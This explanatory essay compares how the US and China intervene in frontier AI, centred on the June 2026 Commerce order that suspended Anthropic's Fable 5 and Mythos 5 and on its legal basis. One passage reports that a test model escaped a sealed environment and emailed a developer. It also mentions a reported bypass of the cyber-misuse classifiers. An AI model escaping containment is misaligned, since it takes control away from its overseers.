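# Will the United States and China intervene differently in frontier AI, and what would make each government act?

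## What does it mean to say that the two countries are diverging?

To say that the United States and China are diverging is to claim that US authorities may act suddenly against a powerful AI model, while Chinese authorities have not, though they could. Companies in these two countries make nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, and both governments can stop, delay or limit what those companies build and release. The claim is based on events in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, cut off two models that customers were already using, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By mid-August, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had published its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, and no Chinese authority had prevented it. These events differ from the usual comparisons, which describe China as the stricter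 of the two. Caixin Global (2026), for example, contrasted China's mandatory filing, licensing and pre-release approval with a US federal approach that relies on voluntary cooperation.

The claim has force because the government with the lighter rules was the one that acted. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the government issued its order to Anthropic. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The Stanford scholar Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack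 Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing models, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not regard Kimi K3, or the recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, as an unacceptable risk. If he is right, Beijing did not lack the power to act, and the two governments differ in what they count as a reason to act.

### Events, powers and a prediction

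The claim bundles together a statement about events, a statement about powers and a prediction, and each needs its own evidence.

As a claim about events, divergence means that Washington forced the withdrawal of a released model in 2026, while Beijing neither did so nor blocked the publication of one. The US action is on record, although the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The claim about China is harder to establish. An essay in The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, lists administrative guidance and party-state channels among Beijing's tools, and an informal instruction to a laboratory leaves no public order. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that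 Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship model without making it downloadable. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a decision is commercial, anticipates a coming rule, or follows an instruction, so the claim about China covers only what Beijing has done publicly.

The statement about powers concerns what each government could do if it wished. The words "though able to" matter here, but they don't apply equally to both governments. China has required companies to test and file public AI services since 2023. The United States showed in June that it could halt a model, but the Cairo Review essay describes a decision process that officials, cloud providers and laboratories improvised, and finds it unclear who has the authority to restrict a release.

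The prediction is that the pattern will hold the next time a dangerous model appears, but it is based on only one US order and a handful of Chinese releases. Webster himself thinks that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness against control. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI technologies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interpreted the draft as Beijing showing that it can cut off its open AI, with no present intention of doing so.

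Another difficulty is that "diverging" describes a direction, and two regimes can be far apart while moving closer together. As early as July, *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) described possible Chinese limits on foreign access as mirroring Washington's moves. The Cairo Review essay describes the United States as moving from market-led innovation towards oversight, and China as moving from stronger supervision towards more selective steering. Someone who accepts that account could agree that the countries behaved differently in 2026 and still deny that they are diverging.

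### What a government can stop, and when

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* defines the frontier as the most advanced AI available at a given time. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near that level, and whether the two countries are diverging depends heavily on how near a model must be to count. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-placed Chinese model, scored 47. If both models belong to the frontier, the two governments are treating similar models differently. If the Chinese models fall short of it, the governments could share the same danger threshold and have acted differently because only US models had reached it. Webster mentions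 a US–UK government analysis that rated the offensive cyber abilities of top Chinese models significantly behind those of top US ones, so this second explanation is worth taking seriously.

How a developer distributes a model matters as much as how strong the model is. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download and modify the model, as Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Nobody can recall those copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, lets users send requests to the model, and can switch it off. By Hedlin's count, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, while the leading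 US models are closed. But a developer's nationality does not determine how it distributes its models. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its earlier Qwen 3.6 closed, which Webster attributes to business reasons.

A government can step in at five points in a model's life:

- During training, it can demand reports or restrict data and computing power. President Biden's order of 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Chinese rules reach back to this stage as well, since companies must screen their training data.
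- During internal use, when only the developer's staff can reach the finished model, it can limit who works with it. The June order touched this point, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
- At release, it can examine the model first, attach conditions or refuse.
- On foreign access, it can require a licence before people or companies abroad receive the model or use it.
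- After release, it can order the developer to withdraw the model.

A government can effectively withdraw only a closed model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can shut down services that run it on its own territory, but copies still circulate elsewhere. A government whose companies publish weights must therefore act before publication if it wants to stop a model from spreading. The absence of a Chinese stop order is weaker evidence of divergence than it first appears, because China could have done little about Kimi K3 after its weights were published. The proper comparison to Washington's action in June would be a Chinese decision to block the release of a finished model's weights.

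### Five measures of difference

A comparison of two regimes needs to cover at least five features of their interventions: what triggers them, when they come, what they target, what legal basis they have, and whether they are compulsory. Calling one regime "stricter" doesn't show which of these features differ. An intervention may target a model's content (what it says), its capability (what it can do), or access by foreigners. The legal basis determines whom an intervention can reach and what a company can do to contest it.

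Suppose two countries, Arden and Brill, both require developers to submit every new model for testing before public release. Arden's testers ask the model political questions and fail it if too many answers stray from the official line. In Brill, they give it copies of hospital software and fail it if it breaks in. A model that is tactful about politics and expert at hacking would pass in Arden and fail in Brill. Both countries require testing before release, but the tests have entirely different aims, and a hospital has reason to care only about Brill's.

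Real instruments come apart in the same way, and they do so within one country as well as between two.

| Measure | US stop order, June 2026 | US voluntary framework under Order 14409 | Chinese testing and filing of public AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A suspected way round Fable 5's safeguards, by Anthropic's account | A developer's choice to take part | A company's plan to offer a service to the public |
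| Timing | After release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Before public launch |
| Aim | Foreign nationals' access to a model with strong cyber abilities | Cyber capability | Mainly content |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | Executive order, without licensing power | Administrative rules dating from 2023 |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | Yes |

In its use of compulsion, the June order is closer to the Chinese filing system than to the framework the president had called for ten days earlier. A comparison with China therefore depends on which of these two US approaches a writer has in mind. A measure's effect can also differ from its aim. The June order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Compliance Week concluded in August that Washington and Beijing now exercise control at the same point,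 when a model is released to the public. That may be correct about timing, but it leaves open what either government would look for at that point.

### The agencies

The US Department of Commerce has two of the most important bodies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on sensitive technology, including AI chips, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends sensitive government networks, decides under Order 14409 which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The White House issues executive orders and coordinates the agencies. Since October it has also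 had a Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes it as a task force with 120 days to recommend a federal role and no regulatory authority of its own.

In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers and tests generative AI services that companies offer to the public. The China Media Project (2025) places it directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, which fits its tests' emphasis on content. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and, with the science ministry, proposes changes to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) steers the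 industry's development and helps write its technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planner, promised in early November to roll out safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers faster, Ding and Anderson report.

### One word for safety and security

A central term in official Chinese texts on AI is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking engineers distinguish the two. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, argues for separate Chinese terms. The paper borrows a definition in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car with poorly performing sensors poses a safety risk, while one that a stranger can take over remotely poses a security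 risk. In ordinary technical Chinese, both are *anquan* risks.

The same Chinese word can be translated as "safety" or "security", and translators differ on which to use. The Chinese drafters of one standard for generative AI put "security requirements" in their own English title, while translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, used "safety" in most of the text. In a related standard, CSET counted more than 30 "safety" risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and the handling of questions about China's political system and history. An English reader who learns that a Chinese model has passed a "safety assessment" may therefore assume it was tested for hacking or bioweapons risks, when the assessment may have covered its answers to questions about history.

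In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure the difference by calculating which words appear near "safety" or *anquan* more often than chance would predict in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025. On their scale, zero means no association and one means that the words always occur together. In the US texts, "safety" was most strongly associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.24) and "testing" (0.23), and "filing" (0.20) was also in the top five. Guo and Zhang interpret the Chinese results as reflecting a state concerned with social order. The association with "stability" supports this, but "society", which they had also expected to rank highly, is not in the top five, while the routine administrative terms "testing" and "filing" are.

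Their account of the US has also become dated. Their texts include the Biden order that President Trump rescinded. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Order 14409 continues an apparent shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

The double meaning of *anquan* can mislead readers in two opposite ways. When Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for "security and controllability" in AI, a reader could have taken him to mean only censorship, or to be endorsing the worries of Western safety researchers. Webster points out that the same speech ended with a call to guard against loss of control. He also passes on a caution from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that "control" in such texts means more than keeping an AI system from going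 rogue. Because *anquan* is so broad, a rule that lets officials act on those grounds could plausibly cover a model's hacking ability without any amendment, even if nobody had hacking in mind when drafting it. The tests a rule requires are a better guide than its wording to whether officials look for that ability. One requirement in the Chinese tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), is that a model answer at least 90 percent of a set of questions "correctly".

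## Why did Washington cut off two released models in June 2026?

Concern in Washington about what a model can do to software grew quickly in April 2026, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic reported that it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own makers, including some in every major operating system. When Anthropic asked the model in one test to try to escape from a sealed computing environment, the model escaped and then emailed one of its developers, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). In later tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026). Defenders count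 on having some time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks, and a hospital or a bank cannot repair all its machines in half an hour.

All these results came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model's reputation, but others took them seriously. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) cites Reuters reports that US banks rushed to fix security holes and that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. Forrest reports that the programme grew from 20 to 150 organisations, including banks, software firms and communications companies.

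### A cancelled order and a signed one

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but called off the signing hours before the ceremony. The draft asked companies to share new models with the government before release, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced it to worries about models like Mythos. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the US lead over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Another possible reason is that several chief executives could not attend, as people familiar with the plans told Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). But Trump's objection to the text was probably real, because the government's time with a model fell from 90 days in the May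 draft to up to 30 in the order he signed in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, relies on cooperation. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer may let officials examine it and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence. Agencies had until 2 July to strengthen federal networks and set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. They had until 1 August to develop the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both deadlines were still weeks away when Commerce acted against Anthropic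 on 12 June.

The order's wording also allowed for what Commerce did. Its disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only "this section", the one on frontier models, and a later clause preserves any authority that departments already have by law. Commerce's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the order did not change it. The order was therefore no guarantee against the government blocking releases.

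### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners for defensive work. Forrest reports that about 150 more organisations in 15 countries got access to it.

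The US government knew about Fable before its launch. According to Anthropic, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards. On launch day, Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* still called whether the safeguards would hold against determined attackers "the big question".

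Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access to either model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used the rule about foreigners to take the model off the market altogether. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg story that Nigeria's News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so it does not settle whether that was the intent.

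Washington restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to lift the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for American organisations, listed in an annex, that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that talks had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

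Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases, but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government also kept a looser kind of control over Mythos 5. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners, at home and abroad, could have access to the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

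The government had the same concern about OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, but it made a request before the public release, and OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic received an order after its release. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had asked for the staggered release while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks.

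### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs, usually work through published lists of controlled goods, software and technology. They also let BIS control transactions because of who might receive an item or what the recipient might do with it, and the letters belong to this part of the rules. The procedure runs as follows:

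1. BIS decides that a company's exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a forbidden use or user. Under the provision that Lutnick cited, section 744.22, the danger is use by the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
2. It writes to the company in confidence, naming the item and the transactions that now need a licence.
3. The requirement takes effect immediately. The company must stop or apply for a licence, and Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience.
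4. The requirement lasts until Commerce changes it. Lutnick's applied "until further notice", and he loosened it on 26 June with a second letter.

An existing regulation lets BIS impose a licence requirement by notifying a company individually, so it does not have to publish a draft rule, collect objections and issue a final text. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes the requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

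Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They typically concern particular counterparties, and broader public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was unusually broad because it covered every foreign national in the world.

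Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Skipping procedural steps is harder to defend under this section. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties pointed out that it requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what entitled him to bypass it.

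### Did it reach the weights or the service?

Lutnick's key sentence mentions neither. It requires a licence to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign country or foreign person. It also covers "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States that the law treats as exports to that person's home country. Sending the weights abroad would be an export, and letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work with them would probably be a deemed export. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so the letter covers them only if answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model.

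Commerce's two letters suggest that the restriction's ordinary wording covered the models' weights and that the department interpreted it to cover remote access too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the closest legal reading of the first letter, concludes that it treats remote access as a controlled "release". Lutnick's second letter supports this reading because it allowed trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. They would not have needed permission if the first letter had covered only the weights. Chris McGuire was more cautious in a conversation on ChinaTalk, saying that the first letter had regulated the export of the model, remote access to it or access through its programming interface "one way or another".

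That interpretation contradicts what the government had told industry for years. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

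Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the best reply Commerce could make, which is that access might let a foreign laboratory extract the technology itself. The laboratory could do this through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay rejects this reply by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude that version from the rule on deemed exports. The essay argues that if laborious reconstruction does not turn a program into a controlled release, distillation should not do so for a model. It also finds that the president's sanctions powers would have been an even weaker legal basis, partly because they exempt "informational materials".

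Section 744.22 is also a difficult basis for Lutnick's restriction because it concerns the military-intelligence services of named countries, while the restriction covered the whole world. Mayer Brown accepts that there are factual grounds to fear what those services could do with these models, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a licence requirement that applies equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer.

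The first legal challenge came from a user of the models, Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of challenging the letter in court.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

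Three explanations circulated for why Commerce acted on 12 June: a weakness in Fable's safeguards, alarm about what the underlying model could do, and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. All three could be true, and each explains some facts better than the others do.

The reported weakness best explains the date of the order. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse, and Anthropic agrees that the order came after the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. In its statement on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic did not mention such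 a request and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Commerce released Fable 5 once Anthropic had built a classifier to block the reported technique, which also fits this explanation.

It is unclear how serious the weakness was. Anthropic tested other models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* treats the finding as the kind of flaw that all software has and that developers routinely patch. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony to Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had evaluated them, he pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic reports CAISI's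 opinion correctly, the body responsible for the technical assessment thought well of the safeguards whose failure supposedly justified the order. But Anthropic is an interested party, and CAISI may have advised differently on 12 June, before anyone had studied the report closely.

Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to vetted partners. Alarm about the underlying capability explains this much better than a weakness in Fable's safeguards does. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On this account, the government wanted time to repair its defences before foreigners could use the model against them. The order of restoration fits that aim, because American operators of critical infrastructure got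 Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait. Commerce lifted the last controls two days before the 2 July deadline for the defensive measures in Order 14409, though the timing may be a coincidence and does not show that agencies had finished the work.

The request to OpenAI is further evidence of general alarm, since the administration had no comparable feud with that company. The main objection is that the capability was not new to officials. They had known about Mythos since April and had helped test Fable, yet the launch went ahead on 9 June. Something must have changed between then and Friday evening, and the Amazon report is the obvious candidate.

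The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage what they sell. In August, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She concluded from the record that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic and had no real fear of sabotage.

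The judgment concerns the actions of February and March, and the court did not consider Commerce's letter. But it shows that the same administration had used national security powers against the same company for other reasons four months earlier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

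Other facts count against spite as the main motive. Commerce negotiated daily and lifted the controls within three weeks, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to ruin the company. The court recorded that by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas. The government may have treated OpenAI more gently because OpenAI agreed to limit its release, while Anthropic, if Sacks is right, refused to withdraw its model. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, even if the response was misguided or disproportionate.

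The evidence suggests that officials who already feared Mythos received a report they found credible, failed to get what they wanted from Anthropic, and took the fastest action available to them. The quarrel probably made them more likely to distrust the company's assurances, though the evidence for that is circumstantial.

### A power without a standard

The most influential early analysis was *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), which Lawfare published three days after the shutdown. He argues that the order had at least a plausible basis in export law, unlike the supply-chain designation, which he calls legally dubious. The strength of that basis depends on what the government meant to control. Commerce had not yet made the letter public, so he works through the possibilities.

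He argues that a control on the weights fits the statute best but does little about the danger. It would not affect ordinary customers. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could instead control dangerous outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That theory would justify blocking particular answers, but to cut off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. The legality of the broad order therefore depends on how good the safeguards were. Anthropic and the government disagreed about that, and no neutral body had decided it.

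Rozenshtein's main conclusion from this is that the government may well have the power to switch off a frontier model but has no standard for using it. There is no threshold of danger, no agreed test and no defined process for a company to contest the finding. He calls the result a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to decide whether the country should license frontier models and, if so, by what rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

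The Harvard essay, which appeared after Bloomberg published the letter, undercuts part of Rozenshtein's analysis. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and identified no dangerous outputs, so Commerce did not use the theory that Rozenshtein thought might support a broad order. The published letter strengthens Rozenshtein's point about the missing standard, because it also contained no criteria for lifting the restriction.

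The argument for the letter is that the government could not wait. If a bypass really works on a model like Mythos, attackers can use it the same day, while drafting a rule takes months and Congress usually takes longer. The voluntary framework was seven weeks from its deadline and could not have compelled Anthropic in any case. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, and Commerce can withdraw it just as quickly if the danger proves smaller than it looked. Sacks presented the order in these terms, as a reluctant last resort. Mayer Brown also observes that Commerce used the tools it had, which does not rule out more precise controls later.

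This argument supports acting on a Friday evening with incomplete evidence, but it is weaker as a defense of giving no reasons, and it does not explain why the restriction on Fable lasted 18 days without published conditions for ending it. Acting quickly also harmed security. *Transformer's Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety and took a valuable tool away from defenders. Axios reported that allied countries had lost some of their ability to defend themselves. An order that distinguished a vetted hospital network from an anonymous user would have done less damage. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the order's bluntness to the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies when evaluators find a problem.

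Commerce could have acted quickly and still set a standard soon afterward. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials knew which technical features worried them, they could publish a control in a holding category of the export list, which would show every developer what level of capability concerns the government. Such a control would still be hard to apply to models served online, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent*, because export law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, and these models are continuously available to anyone who connects.

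Kessler showed little interest in writing such a control when he testified in July. He expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases and named Order 14409 as the current framework, but he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't come forward.

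## Does the United States now have standing rules, and what would make it act again?

By early December 2026 the federal government had a standing procedure for reviewing frontier models, but it kept the text secret and no law required developers to take part. The published rules came from state legislatures and mostly required disclosure. The Commerce Department still had the power it had used in June but had not published a standard for using it.

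### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework foreseen in Order 14409 on schedule and briefed companies on it on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. All but Meta had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Axios. The framework was expected to set terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property while officials have access to a company's unreleased model. The criteria for which models are covered are shared only with developers and researchers who need them. A White House official told Axios that a text could be unclassified but unpublished, which suggests that keeping the framework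 secret, unlike keeping the benchmark secret, is a choice.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's findings, or even disclose that a review took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios, calling the process "productive".

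Groups on the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. These developers most need to know beforehand what would alarm officials, because nobody can recall their models once released. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the text was still unpublished and listed what this left unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. The text appears to have remained unpublished in early December.

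### How a voluntary review can work as a licence

Order 14409 does not require a licence, so a developer does not break federal law by releasing a model without a review. But because the benchmark is classified, a developer may have to ask whether its model is covered. The trusted partners that officials help choose may also be valuable early customers. hightechir argues in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that such a scheme coerces developers through incentives. A developer that skips the review also risks receiving an "is informed" letter after releasing its model.

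The possibility of a letter from Commerce imposing controls can persuade a developer to cooperate with a review, even if Commerce seldom sends one. A shutdown cuts off customers who have already built products on the model, whereas a review delays the launch, and the developer can use that time for its own testing. Lost time alone would not persuade a developer, because Commerce's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and a review can take 30. A developer certain of an identical shutdown might therefore lose fewer days by skipping the review, but nobody knows beforehand how long controls will last.

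Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. His best evidence is GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch but began with a limited preview, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks before its own launch.

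The president's opponents aren't the only people making this argument. A commentator at a right-leaning think tank called the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed it, and by the end of the month he considered himself proved right (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026).

According to HSF Kramer's summary, the administration says the framework is voluntary and balances US leadership in AI against growing concern about cybersecurity. A senior White House official told Politico that the June controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. On this view, the June controls were an emergency response to a failure to cooperate, and ordinary releases would not face them.

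The official's remark supports Conner's view at least as much as the administration's, because it describes a company losing its product after declining a request. Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well. It is harder to apply to the months since August, when reviews have taken place in private and no developer is known to have refused one and released a covered model anyway. The government's response to such a refusal would show whether the framework is voluntary. So far, the evidence is one shutdown, one delayed launch and one submission that the developer praised.

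If this is a licence, it lacks the usual protections, such as published criteria and a right to appeal against a refusal. Conner imagines an administration that secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other, or that holds back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that outsiders would have no way of finding out.

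### Can the testers do the job?

The government's main civilian testing body, CAISI, lacks stable leadership and has stopped publishing its assessments of models. In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent director. The government hired one in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

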